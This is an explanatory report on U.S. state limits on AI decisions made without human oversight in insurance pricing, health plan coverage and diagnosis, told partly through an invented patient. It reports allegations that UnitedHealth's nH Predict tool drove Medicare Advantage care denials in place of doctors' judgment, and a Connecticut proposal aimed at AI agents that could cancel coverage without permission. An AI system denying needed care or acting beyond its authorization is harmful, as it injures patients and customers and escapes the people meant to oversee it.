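# State Limits on AI Decisions Without Human Oversight in Insurance Pricing and Medical Care

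## How insurers and clinics use AI, and who regulates them

U.S. states regulate most insurance and license medical practitioners. A growing number have recently limited what artificial intelligence (AI) may decide without a person in insurance pricing, health plan coverage, and the diagnosis or treatment of patients. Some of these rules reserve a decision for a licensed professional, while others let the software decide but require the company to test it, disclose it or open it to inspection.

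Ruth Kolb, an invented character, runs into such software three times in a year. In January she asks for a car insurance quote on an insurer's website. The insurer has to decide whether to cover her and on what terms, which is called underwriting, and it has to calculate her premium. It chose the premium formula and the factors in it (her address, her car, her driving record) long before she arrived. That earlier work is called rate setting, ratemaking or pricing. People may have argued over the formula for months, but the website applies it in seconds, and no employee looks at her application.

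In spring her back starts to hurt, and her doctor orders an MRI scan. Her health plan pays for such scans only after prior authorization, meaning the plan must approve the scan before she receives it. Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, a health plan's judgment, made before, during or after care, of whether that care is medically necessary. Software at the plan compares the doctor's request with the plan's criteria and finds no record of physical therapy. The plan refuses the scan. This refusal is an adverse determination, a decision to deny, delay or reduce coverage on grounds of medical necessity. If the plan had refused because her policy excludes the service altogether, the decision would be administrative. Most state laws on AI in health coverage would not necessarily apply to such a decision, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*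 (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF.

Kolb appeals and wins. At the imaging center, a program marks a suspicious spot on one vertebra before the radiologist opens the file. The radiologist agrees with the marking and writes the diagnosis.

### Predictive models, generative AI and agents

Nibbelin's *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance* describes a seminar where Jamie Mills, an actuary at the insurer Allstate, sorted insurance AI into traditional machine learning, generative AI that writes and summarizes, and agentic AI that performs actions, such as triggering a step in underwriting.

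Traditional machine learning produces predictive models, which use past data to estimate a number or a category, such as the likely cost of a driver's claims or the chance that a bill is fraudulent or that a shadow on a scan is a tumor. Auto and home insurers use these models to score risks, work out how much each rating factor should change the premium, and estimate damage from photographs, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). State insurance regulators write model rules through the NAIC.

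Insurers have been slower to change how they set rates than the rest of their business. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reported that most home insurers still set rates with traditional techniques and older, static predictive models. He suggested that the transparency state insurance departments require may have held back newer models. Health insurers were even more cautious. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, found that some were researching AI to calculate rating factors, but none had put a model into production for that purpose.

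Both sides of coverage disputes now use generative AI. Clinicians use "ambient scribes", programs that turn a recorded visit into a note, and similar tools to write prior authorization requests. KFF describes how patients can have a program draft an appeal letter from their records and plan documents. Kolb's appeal might well have been drafted by one program and processed by another.

Doctors also use AI for work unrelated to insurance. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 39 percent of physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care, and 30 percent used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The overall share of physicians using AI is less certain, because AMA reports 81 percent and the trade publisher TechTarget reports 72 percent from the same survey.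 Both give 38 percent for 2023, so use has roughly doubled by either figure.

AI agents are the newest tools, and insurers so far use them mostly to deal with customers. Allstate already runs a customer service agent and plans a "personal agentic assistant" for early 2027, which would handle transactions for people who prefer to leave them to a machine (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). Chris Newman, who heads the insurance data standards body ACORD, said insurers are only beginning to look toward agentic AI (Blosfield, 2026, *Insurance AI's Next Test*). Some regulators are already preparing for it. A Connecticut proposal of December 2026 would require insurers to have ways of stopping unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

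### How many insurers use AI

The most widely quoted adoption figures come from four surveys that groups of states ran through the NAIC. Each figure counts insurers that use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it.

| Line of insurance | Report date | Insurers responding | Using, planning or exploring | Definition includes simpler statistical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |
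| Auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |

Current use is lower. Among health insurers it was 84 percent, according to an NAIC release (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) gives the same figure as if it included planned use. Fewer than half of the life insurers were using AI. Among home insurers, 54 percent used AI in claims, 47 percent in underwriting and 35 percent in rating, according to Gaffney.

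The four shares are also a poor basis for ranking the four types of insurer. The states surveyed auto insurers in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and health insurers four years later. As the last column of the table shows, the health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical method in which each factor contributes separately to the prediction, but the auto and home surveys did not. Life insurers came last even with the broader definition, and a 2023 count using the same definition for both would probably have put them further behind home insurers. All four surveys concentrated on larger companies, and the auto survey covered only insurers that wrote more than $75 million in premiums, so the figures provide little information about small insurers. Three of the figures are also old enough that current adoption is probably higher.

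According to Humphreys, 52 insurers in the health survey reported using AI to approve prior authorization requests for individual plans, while 9 reported using it to deny them. The gap was about as wide for group plans. Insurers therefore appear much more willing to let software approve requests than deny them. The count may still understate AI's role in denials, because a model that approves the easy requests also determines which ones a reviewer sees.

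### Degrees of human involvement

"Human oversight" can refer to very different arrangements, and there is no standard vocabulary for them. For the life insurance survey, regulators had insurers assign each model one of three levels defined in NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. In "support", the model provides information without suggesting a decision. In "augmentation", it suggests an answer and a person decides. In "automation", it runs with no human intervention. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses other terms, as summarized by the software vendor Prove AI. A "human in the loop" must approve what the AI does, while a "human on the loop" can intervene in a system that acts by itself.

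Six degrees, from the strongest human role to the weakest, make finer distinctions than either set of terms.

| Degree | What would happen to Kolb's scan | Nearest NAIC level |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides without AI | A physician at the plan reads the request and rules on it. | None |
| A human decides with AI advice | Software summarizes the file or suggests an answer, and the physician rules. | Support or augmentation |
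| A human approves each AI decision | Software prepares the denial, which takes effect only when the physician signs it. | Augmentation |
| A human reviews on request | Software issues the denial, and a physician looks at it only if Kolb appeals. | Automation |
| A human audits samples | Software issues the denials, and a physician later checks some of them, perhaps not Kolb's. | Automation |
| No human is involved | Software issues the denial, and nobody checks it. | Automation |

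Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a physician treated a model's output as advice or merely signed off on it. To distinguish the two, the life survey allowed insurers to describe a model as input to a human denial only if the model could not deny an application by itself and protocols ensured that someone actively reviewed each recommendation instead of adopting it by default. However, the insurers classified their own models, and a written protocol does not show how long a reviewer spends on each file.

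The "automation" level is too broad, since it covers everything from decisions with a right of review to decisions that nobody ever checks. Gaffney reported that about half of the AI models in home underwriting were automated, a third gave support and a sixth augmented a human decision. Those fractions don't show whether a rejected homeowner could reach a person. According to NAIC, 74 of 94 life insurers had a process for contesting an adverse underwriting decision, but only 38 kept a log of contested decisions. Companies without a log cannot easily tell how often their reviewers overturn the model's decisions.

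The degree of automation also varies by task within the same company. Auto insurers run some marketing models with no human intervention, but in claims and fraud detection, AI more often supports or augments a person's decision, according to Cole and colleagues. A health plan may let software approve requests by itself but send every proposed denial to a clinician. In 2025, many health insurers voluntarily pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues, according to KFF.

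### Who regulates what

The state insurance commissioner regulates Kolb's car insurance quote. The commissioner's department oversees pricing, underwriting and claims, and may require an insurer to explain how it uses AI in them. According to the NAIC, an insurer remains responsible for obeying insurance law when it uses AI.

State insurance commissioners are still learning how insurers use AI. As of March 2026, twelve states were piloting a questionnaire that asks a company how many AI models it uses in each operation, from premium quotes to utilization review. A draft of the questionnaire, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, defines a model as having "direct consumer impact" if it automates or augments a decision about consumers, so a model counts even if an employee makes the final decision. California's insurance department was asking insurers in November 2026 how they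 use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). McNamara (2026) reports in *Oregon Proposes Expanding Scrutiny of How Insurance Companies and Banks Use AI* that Governor Tina Kotek has asked the Oregon legislature for $1.4 million to expand scrutiny of AI at insurers and financial institutions.

Which agency has authority over Kolb's MRI request depends on who pays for her coverage, according to KFF. If she or her employer bought a policy from an insurer, the state insurance department oversees the plan, and federal law sets minimum appeal rights. If her employer pays claims from its own funds, as is the case for most workers with employer coverage, the US Department of Labor oversees the plan under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), and state AI rules on claims review probably do not apply.

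The Labor Department has not yet issued guidance on how ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review applies to AI. It has, however, accused a large claims administrator of using simpler automation to deny claims in bulk, without judging medical necessity individually. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the affected patients.

If Kolb were over 65, Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, would probably set the rules. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans may not judge medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review each denial based on medical necessity. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, federal officials are testing AI in the reviewer's role. A pilot program in six states pays technology companies to help make prior authorization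 decisions for certain services. Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial in its managed care plans, but its rules do not mention AI.

Two authorities oversee the diagnosis. The first is the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the program that marked Kolb's scan may be sold, because the program is a medical device. According to an FDA bulletin, AI devices reach the market by one of three routes. The most familiar is 510(k) clearance, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. By January 2026 the agency's public list exceeded 1,300 AI devices, nearly 80 percent of them in radiology, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's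 *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The vendor IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after the September 2026 update.

State medical boards license radiologists and can discipline them for poor care, for example by suspending one who signs a careless report. This arrangement assumes that a licensed person reviews an AI program's output before it affects the patient. When the program makes the diagnosis alone, the board has no license to suspend.

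## State rules on automated insurance pricing

No state appears to forbid insurers from letting AI set prices or to require a person to approve each quote. States instead regulate the pricing formula. Kolb's car insurer, for example, had filed its formula with the state before she asked for a quote. Most of the newer AI rules similarly govern how insurers build, test and document their models, but let the software set each price.

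### How a rate becomes a quote

An insurer starts with records of past policies and claims. Its actuaries estimate how much each characteristic of a driver raises or lowers the expected cost of claims, holding the other characteristics constant, and turn the estimates into multipliers. Suppose Kolb's insurer charges a base rate of $900 a year and multiplies it by 1.15 for her neighborhood, 1.30 for a recent accident and 0.95 for her car. Her premium is 900 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 0.95, or about $1,278. (The numbers are invented.)

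The insurer files its rates and supporting data with the state insurance department. Under a "prior approval" system, it must wait for the department's consent. Under "file and use," it may charge the new rates once it has filed them, and the department can object later. The insurer then programs the filed formula into its quoting software, which applies it to every applicant.

State law gives the department a test for judging the filing. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §33-20* prohibits rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Michigan's code, as printed in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 1013* (2026), applies the same test to car and home insurance and defines each term.

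| A rate is | if |
|---|---|
| Excessive | it is unreasonably high for the coverage and the market lacks reasonable competition |
| Inadequate | it is unreasonably low and either endangers the insurer's solvency or would destroy competition or make coverage hard to get |
| Unfairly discriminatory | it differs from another rate for the same coverage by more than differences in losses, expenses or uncertainty reasonably justify |

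In insurance, unfair discrimination therefore means charging different prices to people whose expected costs are the same, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. An insurer can lawfully charge Kolb more than a driver with a clean record if drivers like her cost more to insure, but it needs credible statistics to show that they do.

The test is the same whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network produced the rate, but the method affects how easily a regulator can apply it. With a table of multipliers, the department can check whether drivers with a recent accident cost about 30 percent more than otherwise similar drivers. In a machine learning model, the effect of an accident may depend on the combination of the driver's car, address and age, so there may be no single multiplier to check. In the surveys that states ran through the NAIC, 40 percent of auto insurers and 46 percent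 of home insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI in rating, according to Cole and colleagues.

Insurance law also gives employees little room to override an individual price. Michigan insurers must apply their underwriting rules "uniformly and without exception". An employee who lowered Kolb's premium out of sympathy would be charging her less than an identical driver, which the ban on unfair discrimination is meant to prevent. An employee can, however, correct the data. If the insurer's database has assigned Kolb someone else's accident, removing the 1.30 factor lowers her premium to about $983. If she thinks 1.30 is too much for one accident, a reviewer can do little, because she is objecting to a formula that applies to everyone.

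### The NAIC bulletin and the evaluation tool

An insurer's rate filing includes the rates and the support for them, but it may include much less about how the insurer chose its data, tested its pricing model or supervised the vendor that sold the model. The NAIC tried to address this with a model bulletin, adopted on December 4, 2023, which a state insurance department can issue under its own name.

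The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make or support with AI, and it creates no new offense. It also describes what regulators expect to find if they investigate. Each insurer should have a written program for its AI systems, with senior managers accountable to the board. The program should cover models from design to retirement, including those bought from vendors. Regulators also encourage insurers to test for errors and bias, and may ask for the records.

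The bulletin does not require a human to take part in any decision. Human involvement is one of several factors in how strict an insurer's controls should be, along with the kind of decision, the possible harm to consumers and how well the company can explain the model's output. An insurer that lets software decide alone should therefore have stronger controls than one whose employees make the final decision. The insurer decides how much stronger, though an examiner may later disagree.

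By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). Adoption has slowed, with 21 jurisdictions adopting it in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. Some adopting states changed the text. Connecticut added a yearly certification that the model bulletin does not contain, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

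An insurer could respond to a bulletin that asks for a written program by producing a good document without running a good program. Cole and colleagues suggest adding guidance on measurable benchmarks and propose that insurers disclose their AI use in a supplement to the annual statements they already file with regulators.

The NAIC's evaluation tool, the questionnaire that twelve states began piloting in March 2026, lets examiners look beyond the document. Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists its four parts. Exhibit A covers the number of AI systems the company has, Exhibit B covers governance (as a narrative or a checklist), Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk systems, and Exhibit D covers the data that feed the models. An examiner could use Exhibit A to learn that an auto insurer has, say, six pricing models, and Exhibits C and D to learn what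 one of them does and which data it uses.

The pilot states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida and Louisiana are on neither of the NAIC's lists, so some insurers there may have had to answer detailed questions about AI before their state issued any AI guidance for insurers.

Participation is optional for the states. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, told regulators that the NAIC has no authority to make states pilot the tool (NAIC, 2025). An insurer has less freedom to refuse once its state asks. Each state would decide which companies to approach, and the states planned to rely on their examination authority to keep answers confidential (NAIC, 2026). In a guide on Mondaq, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised insurers to treat a request as a "de facto early exam-style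 inquiry" that could influence later examinations. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it also keeps customers from seeing the answers.

Trade groups heavily criticized the project before it began, according to *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025). Ten insurers were then due to take part, a small number for a tool meant to work on companies of every size and type. In July 2026, regulators said they needed to tighten several definitions, including the wording on which systems count as material (NAIC, 2026). By August, the tool had been renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026).

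In September the NAIC extended the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. This may be the most important change for pricing, because insurers' AI pricing models are mostly traditional machine learning. Regulators planned two rounds of public comment in the fall and hoped to adopt a final version at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting, according to NAIC (2026). The final version would still be optional for states.

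### Colorado's and New York's tests for discrimination

Colorado and New York go further than the bulletin by expecting insurers to examine whether a model harms protected groups, such as racial groups, even when the model never uses race. A rule has a disparate impact when it produces worse average outcomes for a protected group without mentioning that group. The traditional rate test does not address disparate impact, because a factor that predicts losses passes regardless of its effect on different groups.

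Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, covers "external consumer data" and the algorithms and predictive models that use it. Such data come from outside the insurer's own dealings with the customer and include credit scores, purchasing habits, education and social media activity. An insurer violates the law if the data correlate with a protected characteristic, their use disproportionately harms people with that characteristic, and the harm exceeds what the data's reasonable connection to insurance costs can explain.

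Suppose a score based on shopping habits raises premiums for one ethnic group by an average of 12 percent, but the group's claims cost only 5 percent more. Under the traditional test, the insurer could defend the score by showing that it predicts losses. Under Colorado's law, the insurer would also have to explain why the group's premiums rose by more than the difference in claims.

The statute leaves the details to the insurance commissioner, who sets them for one type of insurance at a time. Regulation 10-1-1 took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and amendments effective in October 2025 extended it to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans. An insurer that uses external data must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, assign responsibility for them to senior managers and the board, document how it tests for unfair discrimination, monitor its models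 once they are in use, and report to the state. It must also have a process for handling consumers' complaints about the data. The regulation does not require an employee to approve each premium.

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, applies to underwriting and pricing by insurers generally. A circular letter explains how the Department of Financial Services reads existing law, so it is guidance rather than a new statute, but insurers who ignore it risk an argument with their regulator. The department expects an insurer to work through three questions before it uses a model or external data, and to repeat the exercise regularly:

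1. Does the model have a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated people or on a protected class?
2. If so, is there a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect?
3. If there is, could the insurer use a different variable or method that meets the same business need with less discrimination?

The third question goes further than the rate test, under which an insurer only has to show that a factor predicts losses. In New York, the insurer should also look for a substitute that has less effect on protected groups. For example, if annual mileage predicted claims nearly as well as an applicant's occupation and had less effect on a protected group, the insurer would have trouble defending its use of occupation.

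In the letter, the department also says that when an insurer refuses coverage or charges more because of AI or external data, it expects the insurer to tell the consumer the specific reasons and identify the data behind them. This explanation can help a customer catch an error like Kolb's misassigned accident. It does little for someone whose data are correct but who belongs to a group that the model disadvantages, because she cannot see other people's prices and must rely mainly on the insurer's own testing for protection.

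### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado also has a law on automated decisions across the economy, and on paper it comes much closer to giving people a human decision-maker. Senate Bill 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a stricter 2024 law that xAI had challenged in court with the federal government's support. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no longer requires risk management programs or yearly impact assessments. The remaining provisions are mostly rights for the person affected.

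The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including decisions about access to insurance. A program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range can qualify, so the technology does not need to be AI in any strong sense. A business must give notice before using the technology, and a prominent public notice reached through a link is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the business must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and give the person a simple way to ask for more information. The person can then correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable.

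Under Colorado's definition of that review, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence, and know the system's inputs and limitations. The reviewer may not simply default to the system's output. As Marmor and colleagues summarize it, the definition sets no minimum time per case, so a trained reviewer with full authority who handles forty files an hour might satisfy most of it. The words "commercially reasonable" could further weaken the right for small decisions. If a review costs $60 and the disputed amount is $40, a business has an obvious argument for refusing.

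The new law, however, treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the part of the insurance code that Senate Bill 21-169 created. A Colorado driver who gets a surprising quote would therefore be protected by the insurer's testing and governance duties, but would probably not have the right to have a person reconsider the quote, which the new law could give a bank customer or job applicant.

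The exception may leave a gap in protection for homeowners. The 2021 statute applies to home insurers, but Regulation 10-1-1 so far covers only life, auto and health insurance. If the exception applies to any insurer subject to the statute, home insurers could avoid the general law's duties before the commissioner has written detailed rules for them. The state attorney general, who alone enforces the new law, must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. Businesses generally have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, a grace period that expires in 2030.

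### Bans on price optimization

Rules against price optimization restrict what an insurer may use a model of any kind for. Price optimization means adjusting a premium to what a customer will tolerate rather than to the customer's risk. Suppose Kolb and a neighbor have the same expected claims and both pay $1,278. A model trained on past renewals predicts that the neighbor would leave after any increase and that Kolb would not shop around, so the insurer raises Kolb's renewal to $1,350 and leaves the neighbor's unchanged. Because their expected claims are still the same, the difference in price looks like unfair discrimination under the ordinary rate test.

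State regulators had already reached that conclusion a decade ago. Virginia's commissioner told insurers in April 2016 that the state had not permitted the practice, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Michigan's department issued a bulletin against the practice in 2024 and said it reviewed rate filings closely to keep it out. Michigan legislators still passed a statute in 2026, and their arguments over its wording show how hard the practice is to define.

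The bill as introduced defined price optimization as varying premiums on any factor unrelated to the risk of loss. Its examples included any measure of price elasticity, or how strongly customers react to price changes. The Insurance Alliance of Michigan, a trade group, supported a ban "in concept" but argued that existing law already prohibited the practice. It also warned that the bill might outlaw discounts that competing insurers offer below the actuarially justified rate, according to Michigan Public's *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior heads to state House* (2026).

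The Michigan Senate rejected an amendment aimed at rates above what the actuarial evidence supports, then passed Senate Bill 1013 by 34 to 3. The House narrowed the ban to cases where property and casualty insurers charge by a customer's price tolerance and this produces adjustments that are "not actuarially justified". The House passed that version 97 to 7, the Senate accepted it 32 to 2, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it on September 21, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026). The law took effect immediately, according to Santiago's *Michigan bans price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking* (2026).

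The final wording may leave insurers some discretion. An actuarial estimate usually comes with a range, and an insurer might try to justify charging the top of the range to customers who rarely shop around and the bottom to those who do. The department and the courts would have to decide whether that is lawful. The trade group's concern may also remain, since a discount offered only to customers who threaten to leave is not obviously justified by their risk.

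West Virginia issued a bulletin a month later, in October 2026, in which Commissioner Erin Hunter wrote that some property and casualty insurers "may be using" price optimization for personal policies. Her office did not explain further when asked, according to *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026). Eleven other states had issued similar notices more than ten years earlier. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry organization, said its researchers knew of no U.S. property and casualty insurer that uses the practice, and State Farm denied using it.

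Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America thinks that insurers have relabeled price optimization. He told Michigan Public that a filing might describe an elasticity model as a "retention model" or a "rating tier". Heller wants executives to declare under penalty of perjury that their filings contain no price optimization, and wants the department to train staff to recognize it. Neither side has produced evidence that settles the matter. The industry's denial depends on how much its researchers can see of confidential pricing models, and Heller did not name a company that was hiding such a model. His proposals would at least make concealment riskier, and the training would be useful even if most insurers are honest, because a reviewer who sees only a column headed "tier" cannot easily tell what went into it.

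### Aerial images and other restricted data

Some states restrict particular data used in pricing instead of the model. Hawaii has prohibited car insurers from using ZIP code factors, citing unfair discrimination and a lack of actuarial support, according to First Consulting's *Property and Casualty News*. Insurers had to file new rates by June 30, 2026, with the changes reaching customers from October. They may still use county-based factors if they can justify them actuarially, and the rule still lets them use AI to calculate every premium.

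Home insurers can also buy photographs taken from planes, drones or satellites, use software to look for a worn roof or an overhanging tree, and decline to renew a policy based on the results. The homeowner may never learn that the picture was two years old or that a dark patch on the roof was a shadow. West Virginia issued a bulletin on home insurers' use of aerial imagery in April 2025, according to AAIS's *Compliance Alerts*.

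The Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 2153* (2026), introduced in January, is one of the more detailed proposals. It would generally bar insurers from canceling a home policy or reducing its coverage solely because of an aerial image or an AI system's reading of one. An insurer could still refuse to renew on that basis alone if it sent the homeowner the dated image, identified the problem, disclosed its use of AI and explained how to dispute the finding. The image normally could not be more than twelve months old. The homeowner would have at least 60 days to send evidence or fix the problem, and an insurer satisfied with the result would have to offer renewal on similar terms.

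This rule is less of a ban on AI decisions than its opening language suggests, because software could still start the nonrenewal and no employee would have to look at the roof before the notice went out. A homeowner whose roof is fine might find the dated photograph more useful than an employee's approval, because she can compare it with the roof. The procedure is less useful to someone who cannot afford a new roof within 60 days.

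The same bill would require all insurers that use AI in ways that may affect consumers to test their systems before use and monitor them afterward. This would turn much of the NAIC bulletin's approach into binding law. Only the commissioner could enforce it.

Louisiana's House Bill 880 would go further on pricing than any of the measures above. As introduced, the Louisiana Legislature's *Louisiana Artificial Intelligence Insurance Fairness Act* (2026) would require an independent actuary or data scientist to audit each algorithmic system for disparate impact every year, and would allow consumers to sue. Home insurers could not use credit scores, social media activity or retail purchases in these systems, even if the data predicted losses. They could still use ZIP codes, education and occupation if they showed either that these factors had no significant disparate impact, or that the impact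 was actuarially necessary and no alternative would discriminate less.

The bill would also give customers a right to human review of adverse actions, which include premium increases. Someone whose premium rose wholly or substantially because of an algorithm could ask for a review within 30 days. A qualified employee with full authority to reverse the result would have to reconsider the case independently and answer within another 30 days. The bill is stricter about claims, where a licensed claims professional would have to approve each final payment decision that an algorithm produced, whether or not the customer complained.

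The right to have a price reviewed would be unusual, and it is unclear how much a reviewer could do. A reviewer could easily correct a wrong address, but overriding a lawful filed rate for one customer would raise the problem of treating identical customers differently. The right might be more useful as a way to collect complaints about the model, if the insurer kept track of them.

### Continuous testing and other proposals

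Regulators review rates mainly when an insurer files them, but a pricing model can become less accurate afterward. This loss of accuracy, which statisticians call drift, can happen when repair costs rise, drivers change their habits, or a data vendor redefines a field without telling its customers. A Connecticut proposal reported on December 4, 2026 would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, according to Rodriguez. Under the state's 2024 bulletin, insurers already certify their compliance once a year. Ongoing testing could reveal a faulty model months before the next certification is due.

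The proposal's other requirement is a way to stop unauthorized AI actions. This would change little for a conventional rating formula, which only returns a price when someone requests a quote. It would matter more for an AI agent with access to customers' policies, which could cancel coverage or change a deductible without permission. An insurer would need to decide in advance what the agent may do, detect when it does something else, and be able to stop it. A person would supervise the system as a whole but would not have to approve each action.

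California and Oregon are at an earlier stage. California's insurance department plans to use its survey of insurers and a public workshop to help it consider future regulation, according to the Oakdale Leader's *Effort focuses on safeguards for AI in insurance*. Oregon's $1.4 million budget request is modest, but a department that receives a complicated pricing model needs staff who can analyze it.

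## State rules on AI in health coverage decisions

States mostly let software set insurance prices, but they have been less willing to let it deny medical care. At least twelve states now restrict how health plans use AI to judge medical necessity, and most require a licensed clinician to make or review a denial. Most of these laws followed a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry about older patients recovering from hospital stays.

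### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation under his Medicare Advantage plan. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in federal court in Minnesota, and other patients have joined the case.

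The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It forecasts how much care, such as a nursing facility stay, a patient will need after leaving the hospital. The program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates a discharge date. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients allege that UnitedHealth used these forecasts in place of doctors' judgment, told employees to keep nursing facility stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and punished those who deviated. If that target applied to each patient, a 20-day forecast would leave about five hours of leeway.

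UnitedHealth Group disputes this. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue.

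Even by the company's account, the forecast could affect coverage. A patient with a short predicted stay may be reviewed earlier, which gives the plan an earlier chance to stop paying. However, the coordinator can choose another date, and a physician still has to issue the denial.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims of negligence, bad faith, unjust enrichment and unfair insurance practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). He found federal Medicare law displaced most of the patients' claims, but he let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Either side could therefore win without establishing whether nH Predict was accurate.

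In its March 9 *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design, staff incentives and the company's internal AI review board, but not the source code. The patients have until December 31, 2026 to ask for class action status. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced a physician in any denial. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit, and Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx.

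### What the "90 percent error rate" measures

The patients allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which is the share of denials that UnitedHealth or a federal administrative law judge reversed after a patient challenged them. They make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but that number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

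Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites 2023 figures for all Medicare Advantage plans. The plans made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

Those reversals amount to about 10 percent of all denials. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million, so the figures do not show how many of them were wrong. The overall error rate would be about 10 percent if all of the unappealed denials were correct, and more than 80 percent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

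Appealed denials are probably not typical of all denials. Patients are more likely to appeal when their case looks strong and a doctor will write a letter for them, which would make the overturn rate too high an estimate for all denials. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not understand the notice.

A reversal also does not always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the file. Kolb's plan refused her MRI because it found no record of physical therapy. If her doctor sent the missing record with her appeal, the plan approved the request based on evidence the first reviewer did not have. Kolb still had to wait for a scan she needed, but more accurate software might not have helped her. The national figures combine denials that involved AI with denials that did not, so researchers cannot use them to calculate an error rate for AI.

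### The Senate inquiry

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how denial rates changed as UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS automated their reviews. The three companies insure nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. From 2019 to 2022, all three denied post-acute care far more often than other care, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). In 2022, Humana's denial rate for post-acute care was 16 times its overall rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

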